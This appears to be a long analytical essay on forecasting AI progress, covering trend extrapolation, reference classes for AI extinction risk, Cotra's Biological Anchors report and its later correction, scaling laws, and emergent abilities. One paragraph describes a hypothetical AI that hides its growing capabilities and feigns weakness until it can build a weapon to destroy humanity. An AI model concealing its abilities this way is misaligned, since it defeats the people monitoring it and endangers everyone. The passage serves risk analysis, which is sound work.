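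Marc Lange's version of the coin example helps the extrapolators. In it, the 99 flips strictly alternate between tails and heads. Anyone can see the pattern, so the person who only watched the flips seems about as trustworthy as the one who called them in advance. A straight line through many points is more like these alternating flips than like the random flips of the original example, which are closer to a curve with a bend for every point.

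Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, attribute the difference to overfitting, which means matching the errors in the data as well as the pattern, as the cubic curve through four benchmark scores did. They suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. A retrospective fit can therefore deserve some trust if the analyst uses few adjustable numbers, or a criterion that penalises extra ones. But Shmueli notes that such criteria don't account for how many versions the analyst has already tried.

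Traders often run into this problem. *The Validation Crisis* (Saks, 2026), a self-published book by an engineer in Warsaw who builds trading systems, describes six or seven strategies that looked spectacular in backtests and then collapsed under proper checks. Saks thinks AI forecasters make the same mistake when they report a range without widening it for all the variants they could have tried. Before calculating the effect, he predicted that a correction from finance would make the range in Leopold Aschenbrenner's well-known forecast at least 2.3 times as wide, but the factor came out at 1.285. A four-year range would grow to a little over five years, when he had expected more than nine.

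That is a modest correction, and even the 1.285 is uncertain. Saks says forecasters rarely disclose how many variants they tried, and that the method assumes a stability which AI progress lacks. His result supports the weak version at most, and he claims only that the forecasts are overconfident, not that they are wrong.

### Which height brings which ability

A forecaster can name the measure in advance, avoid overfitting and predict the number correctly, yet still not tell people what they wanted to know. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this the main problem with extrapolation. People mostly care about what happens in the world when the measure reaches a certain level, and nobody knows at what level an AI could kill everyone. So *If Anyone Builds It* does not try to forecast when a developer will use 10²⁷ operations to train a system, or what would follow.

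In the 2021 exchanges, Yudkowsky gave an example of a forecast that came true but was not much use. The roboticist Hans Moravec had correctly predicted that by about 2010 a $10 million supercomputer would perform some ten trillion operations a second, which he thought might match a human brain. AI with human abilities did not arrive with those computers, and nobody knew how to use the trend in computing power to predict what AI could do.

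GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, caused a similar argument. One participant plotted its result on a standard test of text prediction and found it only a year or two ahead of the trend. The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that nothing on the chart marked the score at which language models stopped being toys and became useful. He asked who had predicted in 2018 what a model with that score could do, and got no names. He also asked what abilities a model ten times as large would have, and complained that the chart could be used to predict only a lower perplexity, meaning better text prediction.

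The best answer to the objection is that researchers can study how a measure such as perplexity relates to the abilities people care about. Google's researchers compared the perplexity of chatbots with human ratings of how sensible and specific their replies were, and the points fell close to a straight line. Forecasters can also extrapolate a measure that is closer to what they care about. Christiano was willing to forecast company revenues, the jobs that AI does, and scores on particular tasks. Another participant found it suspicious that the quantities that changed smoothly were always easy to measure, while those that changed suddenly were always too vague to bet on.

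This answers Gwern better than it answers Yudkowsky and Soares. The link between perplexity and the quality of a chatbot's replies is another fitted curve, which people can fit because they have chatbots to rate. No AI has yet been able to kill everyone, so there are no data for estimating the score at which one could. METR's time horizon is closer to useful work than perplexity is, but there are no data linking it to that ability either.

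Yudkowsky adds that even a measure of effects in the world can fail to show a change until late. He accepts that nobody picked world output, Christiano's preferred measure, for its smoothness. But he thinks it grows smoothly because many separate bottlenecks hold it back, so an important technology can exist for years and barely affect it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he expects regulators could keep self-driving cars off the roads for longer than AI takes to become dangerous.

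An AI might also hide what it can do. The same post describes an AI whose IQ doubles every six months and that needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that would destroy humanity. Once its IQ reaches 200, it would have to pretend to be weaker for only a year, and forecasters watching its scores would see a slowdown just before the disaster. By Christiano's reasoning, clumsier attempts at deception should come first and give people some warning, but the warning would help only if somebody recognised those attempts and stopped trusting the scores.

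### Events with no precedent

Distributional reasoning needs a reference class, and for some events it is hard to say what belongs in one. Insurers can count past house fires, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path. But there are no past AI takeovers to count, and there is no accepted theory for calculating the chance of one.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base decisions on these probabilities. They think putting a probability on a guess only makes it look like evidence. Their objection covers rare, unique or far-off events in systems that are not purely physical. It doesn't rule out forecasting next year's benchmark scores, so they too hold the weak version.

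The 2021 debate over AI takeoff speeds gives some support to this objection, because both sides could find precedents. Yudkowsky compared AI to nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers' aeroplane and Bitcoin, none of which had a slightly worse version a year earlier. Christiano compared it to the Industrial Revolution, computers and ships. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* calls this "reference class tennis".

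In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) estimated the chance that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, would cause human extinction by 2070. His starting estimate ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which reference classes he used and how he combined them.

Estimates for a less extreme question vary less, but still widely. In the 2021 discussions, one participant surveyed technologies without looking specifically for jumps and estimated that 24% had a large one. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the figure for AI might be as low as 5%. He argued that the field was already 60 years old, so people had probably found many of the easy gains, and that a jump around human level is a more specific prediction than a jump somewhere along the curve. Both used the historical record, but their estimates differed because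 they depended on a judgment about how much AI resembles the other cases.

Freitas Groff still sees some value in the exercise. He thinks reference classes give a reason to take the risk seriously without relying on speculation, and that most of them don't support odds of extinction above one in two. Those findings would be informative to someone who had been sure of either safety or doom. They are much less helpful to a government deciding what to spend, since odds of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 call for very different budgets.

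Defenders of probabilities reply that leaving out the number doesn't remove the judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is also a prediction about an event with no precedent. They want governments to choose policies that do some good whether the risk is high or low. That is sensible, but a policy worth having when the risk is negligible may be far too weak if the risk is 1 in 6, so somebody still has to judge how likely the high figures are. If that judgement is stated as a probability, other people can at least see it and argue with it. Extinction forecasts can't build up a track record, though, because nobody would be alive to check one that came true.

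Yudkowsky had listed many of these analogies in 2013 and concluded that they contradicted one another and that forecasters should therefore reason about how AI itself works. But he has kept using analogies, especially the one between chimpanzees and humans. Rob Bensinger, who took his side in 2021, said that anyone estimating the effect of the first atomic bomb should have used physics and spent little or no time on the first steam engine or telescope. Shah agreed that people had good reason to expect a jump from nuclear weapons, since they relied on entirely new physics, but he saw nothing comparable in AI.

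## The case for modelling causes, and the test of Biological Anchors

A trend line can't show when it will bend. People who build structural models think they can sometimes tell, because some of the causes they include have limits. The simplest example is spending. John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that spending on the largest training runs grows about 2.5-fold a year, and that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million to train. If nobody will spend more than about $300 billion on a single run, which is 1% of current American GDP, spending would reach that limit after about seven years, around 2032. Crox also reports that effective compute grows about 12-fold a year. Without growth in spending, it would grow only about fivefold a year, and any trend in AI scores that depends on effective compute should bend at the same time.

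Crox expects the limit to constrain companies from about 2030, since they also have to pay for the chips that serve their customers. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) forecast that growth in training computation would slow by around 2029. Both forecasts give a date and a reason, as Astral Codex Ten asks of anyone who predicts that AI progress will stop.

Modelling causes is difficult because the modeller has to put a number on each one. Cotra tried this in her 2020 Biological Anchors report, which put the median date for transformative AI in the early 2050s. Within two years she had moved her own estimate to 2040.

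### How the report reached the 2050s

Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, asked Cotra, then an employee, to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) warned that her 169 pages might well contain errors and asked people not to share individual charts.

She narrowed the question to one she could calculate, the year when a developer will first be able to afford the computation to train a "transformative" model, meaning one whose effects would be at least as profound as those of the Industrial Revolution. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022) explains why she concentrated on computation. Researchers had proposed many successful AI designs decades before computers were fast enough to make them work. Computation is also easy to measure. The amount used in training had grown ten-billion-fold since 2010, while the best-known study of algorithms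 had found only a 44-fold gain since 2012.

Nobody knew how much computation a transformative model would need. Cotra took the human brain as proof that some amount is enough, and asked how much had gone into producing the brain. She gave a weight to each of six answers, which she called anchors.

| Anchor | What it counts | Middle estimate (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
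| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-like network, with feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-like network, with feedback within 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same brain-like network, with feedback within 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
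| Evolution | All activity of nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the anchors suggest | – | 10% |

The lifetime anchor assumes that people can train an AI about as efficiently as a child learns. Cotra thought this was far too optimistic, partly because the things people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one had the computing power of a nematode worm.

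The three neural-network anchors carry 65% of the weight, and they depend on two guesses. The first is the size of the model, which Cotra assumed to be about ten times that of a human brain in case artificial networks are less efficient, according to Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI*. The second is the horizon, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped. A million tries at a one-second task require far less computation than a million tries at a task that takes months. But a model that has learned to write a good next sentence can write a whole essay by repeating that step, so a long task doesn't always need a long horizon. Cotra considered horizons from one second to a billion seconds and called the horizon her largest source of uncertainty.

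The weights, added from the top of the table down, pass 50% in the medium-horizon row. The median of the whole distribution is therefore near 3 × 10³⁴ operations, about 300 billion times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

Cotra then asked when anyone could pay for this. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold, and that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run would rise rapidly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. If algorithms halve the computation needed every two and a half years, these trends together multiply effective compute by 1.32 × 1.32 × 1.41, or about 2.5, every year.

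A rough calculation shows how this leads to the middle of the century. Karnofsky wrote in 2021 that training a model ten times the size of a brain on the hardest human tasks would cost about a million trillion dollars. Cutting that to $1 trillion takes 20 halvings. If falling prices and better algorithms each halve the cost every two and a half years, 20 halvings take 25 years, which gives 2046.

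The full calculation assigns probabilities to a wide range of requirements, so its forecast covers many years. Epoch AI lists a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050. She thought the calculation overstated the chance of early dates, since unforeseen obstacles such as regulation could get in the way, and understated the chance of late ones, since researchers would have time to find other routes.

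### What Davidson added

In Cotra's calculation, AI does not speed up its own development before the transformative model arrives. Tom Davidson's 2023 model, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, adds two kinds of feedback. AI that can do part of the work attracts more investment, and it also does some of the research that improves chips and algorithms.

Davidson measures progress by the share of tasks that AI can automate, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. A task counts if automating it would be profitable and organisations could adjust within a year. He estimates that effective compute must rise a hundredfold to get from 1% of tasks to 20%, and a further ten-thousandfold to reach 100%. In his model, investors recognise AI's potential and sharply increase their spending once AI can automate 20% of AI research tasks.

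At 2.5-fold growth a year, four orders of magnitude would take ten years. With the feedback, Davidson expects about three years, according to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*. The overall forecast changes less, because most of the wait comes before AI can do much research. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, reports in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that the median fell from 2053 to 2043. Crox gives about 2040 for the interactive version, which forecasts when AI will be able to do every economic task.

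### The report card

Crox replaced Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's measurements, and Alexander's post-mortem of February 2026 relies on Crox's work. Crox says Davidson assumed effective compute was growing about 2.5-fold a year, when it was growing about 12-fold. Alexander puts the measured figure at 10.7, combining 3.6-fold growth in physical computation with a threefold gain from algorithms. He also gives 3.6 as the expected rate, which looks like a mistake, since 3.6 is his figure for physical computation alone and Cotra's own trends also multiply to about 2.5.

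The number of years it takes to cross a gap is the gap in orders of magnitude divided by the base-10 logarithm of the annual growth factor. Davidson puts the gap between automating 1% of tasks and automating all of them at six orders of magnitude. The gap between GPT-3 in 2020 and Cotra's middle estimate is roughly twelve.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Years to cross 6 orders | Years to cross 12 orders | Date, starting in 2020 |
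|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (assumed) | 15.1 | 30.2 | 2050 |
| 3.6-fold (assumed, according to Alexander) | 10.8 | 21.6 | 2042 |
| 5.8-fold (assumed, with only algorithms corrected) | 7.9 | 15.8 | 2036 |
| 10.7-fold (measured, according to Alexander) | 5.8 | 11.7 | 2032 |
| 12-fold (measured, according to Crox) | 5.6 | 11.1 | 2031 |

The real models let growth rates change over time, but this simple division reproduces most of the difference between Cotra's date and recent ones.

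Alexander mainly blames the estimates of algorithmic progress. Cotra and Davidson had assumed gains of about 30% a year, and the measured gain was 200%. In Davidson's model, though, the error in physical computation was almost as large. If algorithms contributed a factor of 1.3 to his total growth of 2.5 times a year, physical computation contributed about 1.9, but it actually grew around fourfold. Correcting only the algorithmic gains brings the table's date forward to 2036, and correcting everything brings it to 2031 or 2032.

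Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They measured how much computation six image-recognition systems from 2012 to 2019 each needed to match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. The requirement had halved about every 16 months. A colleague's reading of older work by Katja Grace suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months for other problems. Cotra lengthened the halving time to two or three years because researchers could optimise directly for these narrow tasks but not for a transformative model. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of her forecasting model.

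Her adjustment explains only part of the miss. With the original 16 months, effective compute would still have grown only about 3.1-fold a year, which gives 2044. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* later analysed a hundred image-recognition systems and found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling computation every nine months, or increasing it 2.5-fold a year. Alexander thinks the 16-month estimate was slower because matching AlexNet had become easy, and algorithms improve much more slowly on easy tasks, where researchers have already found the simple gains, than on hard ones.

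Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 once it has Epoch AI's numbers. Crox's own breakdown is less favourable to the original model, because the new growth rates alone move the date only from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also cut the computation required for full automation by a factor of 5,000, from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³². He based this on his estimate that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and then applied Davidson's gap. With both changes, the model gives late 2028. Crox's scenarios run from 2026 to 2035, with a mean of 2030. He calls the cut in the requirement the more debatable change and admits that the 2.5% is hard to ground in data.

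The forecast dates cannot be checked yet, because AI that can do every economic task does not exist as of December 2026. Both 2030 and 2052 are still possible, so when Alexander calls Cotra's median 20 years too late, he is comparing it with what informed people now expect. Researchers have measured the growth rates, however, and the assumed ones were clearly too low.

### One bad input or a bad method

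Alexander thinks the structure of Biological Anchors was sound. Cotra expected AI to improve mainly through larger training runs, with progress measurable as effective compute, and Alexander thinks this happened. He concludes that "mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project", but finds it encouraging that better inputs would have produced a forecast that still looks good six years later.

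The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist had earlier argued that Cotra's model depended mainly on one assumption, that Moore's law would continue, and that her forecast of algorithmic progress rested on a single paper about image classifiers. Alexander thinks he was wrong about Moore's law but right that a complicated model can depend on one or two numbers, some of them little more than guesses. A participant in a discussion of *A review of the Bio Anchors report* makes a similar point about the brain's "special sauce", meaning whatever the brain has that an equally large artificial network lacks. Someone who thinks the brain has a lot of it can accept every other number in the report and still not be persuaded by the result.

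Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that Cotra had treated the halving times for prices and algorithms as single fixed values rather than as distributions that change over time. By the figures in the table, if she had given a one-in-five chance to algorithms improving threefold a year, a fifth of her simulated futures would have crossed the twelve orders of magnitude by 2036. With growth fixed at 2.5-fold, none would have crossed them before 2050. A formal test of how much each input mattered might also have shown her that algorithms deserved more of her time.

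But distributions help only if they are wide enough to include the truth. The halving times in Cotra's evidence ranged from 13 to 36 months, while a threefold gain each year means a halving time of less than eight months. Even a forecaster who used the whole published range would have got 2042 at the earliest from the table's sum. Hobbhahn guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, though he had two more years of data.

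Yudkowsky rejects the whole approach. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is an imaginary dialogue that opens in 1988 with Moravec's forecast of strong AI by about 2010. Yudkowsky argues that people can sometimes foresee an invention but can almost never foresee when it will arrive, and that the computation an AI needs depends on methods nobody has yet discovered. Alexander paraphrased him in 2022 as predicting that, two years before the world ends, someone will publish another biological estimate that puts AI 30 years away.

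Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* says this misreads the report, which neither assumes that today's deep learning will be the method used nor rules out a change of paradigm. Alexander adds that no such change has happened. The closest he finds is a bend in the trend around 2024, when developers began letting models compute for longer before answering, and he thinks it is too small to matter on a scale of many orders of magnitude.

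People who side with Yudkowsky see that bend as the kind of event he had in mind, because it brought large gains without a matching increase in training computation. Defenders can keep the model by counting the bend as algorithmic progress. But if every new idea counts as algorithmic progress, such gains can't disprove the model, and the forecaster still has to predict how quickly new ideas will come.

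Yudkowsky also expected AI sooner than Cotra did. He reasoned that either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something better before the 2050s. Alexander gives him credit for this, and expert opinion has since moved toward his view. But his forecast was much easier to get right because he gave few dates. Alexander's 2022 review, *Biological Anchors*, found little more than an even bet on 2030 that Yudkowsky had made half in jest.

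### How errors travel through a chain of estimates

Estimates built from several guesses can be surprisingly accurate. If someone multiplies five quantities and gets each wrong by a factor of two, some guesses will be too high and others too low. On a logarithmic scale the errors add up like the steps of a random walk, so the typical total error is a factor of 2^√5, or about 4.7. If all five guesses are wrong in the same direction, the factor is 32. Alexander notes that Cotra's smaller errors were all in the same direction as her large one.

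An error in a growth rate is worse, because it compounds every year. If a forecaster assumes that algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year when they really improve threefold, the forecast will be too low by a factor of 2.3 after one year and about 4,300 after ten.

Yudkowsky's supporters reply that errors cancel only when each guess is roughly right. A guess about something nobody understands could be wrong by any factor, and so could a product that includes it. They also don't think averaging the anchors solves this. Averaging the readings of two bathroom scales probably gives a better answer than either reading, because both scales measure the same weight, but Cotra's anchors are rival theories about what to measure. If training an AI is like a childhood, the evolution anchor is irrelevant, and including it in the average only moves the answer away from the truth. *Roodman's thoughts on biological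 anchors* reports that the economist David Roodman made the "ecumenical" approach to the anchors his main criticism of Cotra's report in April 2020, before its release.

Alexander answers that the extreme anchors cancel out. The forecast barely changes if one keeps only the most plausible anchor, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days. This shows that including the nematodes had little effect on the forecast, but it doesn't show that the remaining anchor is right.

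*Open Thread 422* relays a more specific criticism from David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra estimated that the AI algorithms of 2020 were about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, give or take one. Her reference points included comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, despite enormous improvements in algorithms in between, so they can't be evidence of how efficient algorithms were in 2020. Alexander found the point interesting and asked whether everyone had missed it.

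Still, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by only two and a half years at the 2.5-fold annual growth Cotra assumed, and by less than one year at the measured rate of 12-fold. The anchors run from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ operations, a range that takes 33 years to cross at the first rate and under 13 at the second. So the faster computation and algorithms improve, the less uncertainty about the requirement matters, provided the true requirement lies within that range. Yudkowsky objects that nobody has grounds for assuming it does, and no measurement so far has provided any.

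Later modellers have mostly kept Cotra's chain of spending, prices and algorithms but taken the computing requirement from other sources. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* took it from a separate theoretical framework and still gave transformative AI a high chance of arriving by 2050. Crox starts from the share of research that existing AI can do, and the AI Futures Model, described in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), originally started from METR's time horizons. New data can at least correct estimates like these, but it is hard to see how it could correct one based on comparing kidneys with dialysis machines.

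The rate of algorithmic progress is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) collects estimates whose error bars span 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its best guess is about tenfold, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. If physical computation grows fourfold a year, a combined gain of six orders of magnitude would take almost seven years with twofold algorithmic progress and about two and a half with fiftyfold. The threefold figure that Crox and Alexander used to correct Cotra may itself be too low.

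These models also multiply their inputs together as if the gain from algorithms were the same at every scale, and there is some evidence against this. Epoch AI describes experiments that compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer reduced the computation needed by a factor of 6.3 in small training runs, and by a factor of 26 in runs 30 times as large. The experiments stopped far below the scale of commercial systems, so nobody knows how far this pattern continues. If it continues, algorithmic gains partly depend on growth in computation. A limit on spending would then slow algorithmic progress too, and effective compute would grow more slowly than the fivefold a year that simple multiplication gives.

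## Do fits on existing models predict the next model's scores?

A developer about to train a large model is better placed to forecast it than anyone outside the company. The developer can train several small models by the same method, changing only the scale, and extrapolate from the results. Under these conditions, fitted curves predict one quantity very well, which is evidence against the strong version of the critics' claim.

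### Predicting the average error

That quantity is the loss, a language model's average error at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The error on each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave that token a one in four chance, the error is 1.39. Perplexity, the measure in Yudkowsky and Soares's example, is *e* raised to the power of the loss.

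A scaling law is a fitted formula that links a model's error to its size, data or training computation. For GPT-4, OpenAI used

*L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*,

where *C* is the training computation and *b* is negative, so the first term shrinks as computation grows. The last term, *c*, is the error that no amount of computation removes, since nobody can predict text perfectly.

Suppose *c* is 1.00 and three small models, each trained with ten times as much computation as the one before, reach losses of 2.00, 1.80 and 1.64. The loss above *c* shrinks by a fifth at each step, so after two more steps the total loss should be 1.41. Subtracting the latest drop of 0.16 twice would give 1.32 instead.

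OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of this kind. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using its partial results, OpenAI fitted the formula to models trained with up to 10,000 times less computation. OpenAI then predicted GPT-4's final loss on its own computer code, which was not in the training data. The prediction and the result match closely on OpenAI's published chart, though OpenAI gives no figure for the error.

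OpenAI also forecast something closer to an ability, namely how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems from a test called HumanEval. It found that the average of −ln(pass rate) roughly followed a power law:

average of −ln(pass rate) = α*C*^(−*k*).

If the left-hand side is 2.0 for a small model, its typical pass rate is about 14%. If every tenfold increase in computation halves the left-hand side, the typical pass rate rises to 37%, then 61%, then 78%. The pass rate rises by uneven amounts, but the left-hand side falls by the same factor each time, so a forecaster can extend the trend.

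OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and recorded its predictions before training ended. The predictions were accurate for most of the groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. The method requires a pass rate above zero from every small model, so it covers only problems that small models already solve occasionally. Erdil would expect extrapolation to do well on those. The method could not have forecast success on a problem that no smaller model had solved.

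On some tasks, extrapolating from earlier models would have given the wrong direction of change. In hindsight neglect, for example, a model has to judge whether someone was right to take a bet, given the odds and regardless of the outcome. Larger models had done worse at this than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. A line through the older scores would have predicted a further decline, even though the formula correctly predicted GPT-4's loss.

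OpenAI planned to register predictions for more abilities before future training runs and hoped that other developers would do the same. Almost three years later, Sarma and colleagues still named a lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's weaknesses.

### Why an average is easier than a single task

Forecasters outside the labs usually have to work from published scores. David Owen did so in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), using BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. His extrapolations to models trained with ten times as much computation missed the average score on a set of hard tasks by about 6 percentage points, and scores on individual tasks by about 18. A tenfold increase takes about 20 months if physical computation grows fourfold a year.

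Averages are easier to predict partly because errors on single tasks cancel. If those errors were independent, the average over the 23 tasks in the hard set would be off by only about 4 points. The actual error of 6 points suggests that the tasks share some of their errors, as they would if a whole generation of models turned out better than expected.

Averaging scores across tasks also hides jumps on individual tasks. A benchmark might have 100 tasks, each of which goes from complete failure to complete success at some level of computation. If ten tasks switch with every doubling of computation, the average rises by ten points each time, and a forecaster can extend that trend without knowing which ten tasks come next. Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly reply that people wanted to know which tasks the next model would be able to do.

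### Sudden jumps

Such switches do seem to happen. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of abilities that small models lacked and larger ones had. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of short sums until they reached about 2 × 10²² training operations, and then improved sharply. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as many did much better. By Wei and colleagues' definition, nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models.

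One of their examples should also worry people who prefer to reason from causes, because a causal explanation missed an improvement that extrapolating a flat trend would also have missed. In a test called Word in Context, models judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one worked example, and its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be to blame. They proposed training a model of similar size with a different design. Google's PaLM later beat chance without any major change of design, using about five times as much computation as the largest models that had failed.

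A year later, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo) argued that most of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a model has to write a five-digit number and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole number right with probability *p*⁵.

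| Chance of getting one digit right | Fully correct answers | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 97% | 86% | 0.15 |

The last column falls steadily as the model improves, while the middle column stays low for a long time and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates the effect. A model that is fully correct 0.5% of the time scores zero on a 100-question test about 61% of the time, so a researcher may conclude that it can't do the task at all.

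Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. When they counted wrong symbols instead of wrong answers, the models improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict scoring but asked many more questions, even the smallest models beat chance. They also found that over 92% of the jumps other researchers had identified in BIG-Bench appeared under just two scoring rules, which both give full credit or none. That percentage would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those two rules.

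*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, objects to another of their tests, a formula that detects jumps by dividing the total rise in scores by the median step between models. In the survey's example, four models score 5, 10, 20 and 90%. The total rise is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the result is 8.5, too low to count as a jump even though the last step is 70 points. According to the survey, some tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation from French, also still show jumps under other scoring rules.

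*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports similar evidence from MMLU and a Chinese exam. Even when scored by the probability they gave to the right answer, which can rise by any small amount, models began to improve only once their loss had fallen below a certain threshold. A forecaster who knew the threshold could use a scaling law to predict when a model would cross it. But a forecaster whose models all have losses above the threshold has no data from which to estimate it.

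Strict scoring explains many of the jumps but probably not all of them. Where it does, a forecaster can extrapolate the smooth measure and convert the result to the strict score. But the conversion magnifies errors, especially for long answers. If an answer has 50 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, it will complete 61% of its answers correctly. A forecaster who predicted 98% per step would expect 36%, so a one-point error on the smooth measure becomes an error of about 25 points on the score people care about.

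### Why multiple-choice scores stay hard to predict

Multiple-choice tests have short answers, so they should avoid this problem. They have another, because a model's score depends on the probabilities it assigns to the wrong answers as well as the right one. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces this effect across 12 benchmarks and five model families. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if it spreads the other 0.6 evenly, giving each wrong option 0.2, but incorrectly if it puts the whole 0.6 on one wrong option.

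Training on more text makes the right answer more probable in a fairly regular way, but it can also make the wrong answers more probable. Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely the model's score on each question in ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, followed training computation. When the score was the logarithm of the right answer's probability, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When they rescaled the probabilities so that the four options added up to one, the correlation was above 0.75 for only about 40% of the questions. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

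This result complicates the findings of the earlier paper on jumps, whose three authors also worked on this one. In 2023 they made jumps disappear by switching to the Brier score, which grades the probabilities a model gives to all the options. In 2024 they found that the Brier score did little to restore the link with computation, so a smoother measure is not always more predictable.

They also warn that averaging over questions does not cancel this source of error. When a model moves probability from one wrong option to another, the effect depends on whether either was close to overtaking the right answer. They suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option separately, but for a given probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude. Nobody had shown that such forecasts would work.

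### How often a simple fit holds

A forecaster might hope that most tasks are well behaved and that the awkward ones just get more attention. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to an earlier study of 46 tasks to check. They looked for scores that follow a simple curve,

*y* = *a*e^(*cx*) + *b*,

where *y* is the task score and *x* measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, fitted it closely. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and fell again, jumped, showed no trend, or were too noisy to tell.

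Even a good fit can depend on choices that look harmless. To compare models trained on different collections of text, researchers have to measure their loss on some common text. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections, RedPajama and C4, using a test of answering questions in conversation. The RedPajama models looked better when they measured loss on text from C4, but the C4 models looked better when they measured it on computer code, even though the models and their test scores were the same.

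Results also differed between research teams. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one team's experiments but followed a clean curve in another's, partly because the teams gave the models different numbers of answer choices. On a third test, BoolQ, one team found no trend because its models were too similar, while the other found one across a wider range of models. Too narrow a range may also explain some of the 28 failures among the original 46 tasks, so the 39% success rate could be too low for a forecaster with a wider range of models. I also wouldn't apply that figure directly to today's largest systems, since the models in these experiments were small.

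Still, the 18 successes show only that the curves fit past data. Lourie and colleagues did not test whether the curves predicted how larger models would perform. They advise researchers to check each task in their own setting before relying on a scaling law.

### A forecast for January 2026

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested predictions on existing models, then published forecasts for future ones. They used 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models into four groups by release date, fitted each method to the first group and scored it on the second, then fitted it to the first two and scored it on the third, and so on. They graded the full forecasts only on the best models, which people most want to predict.

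Two of the six methods predicted a model's benchmark score directly from its training computation or release date. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability and then converted it into a benchmark score with an S-curve. One measure was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. The other, PC-1, is the single number that best summarises a model's scores on many benchmarks. The table gives the typical error (the root-mean-square error) in percentage points.

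| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from computation | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

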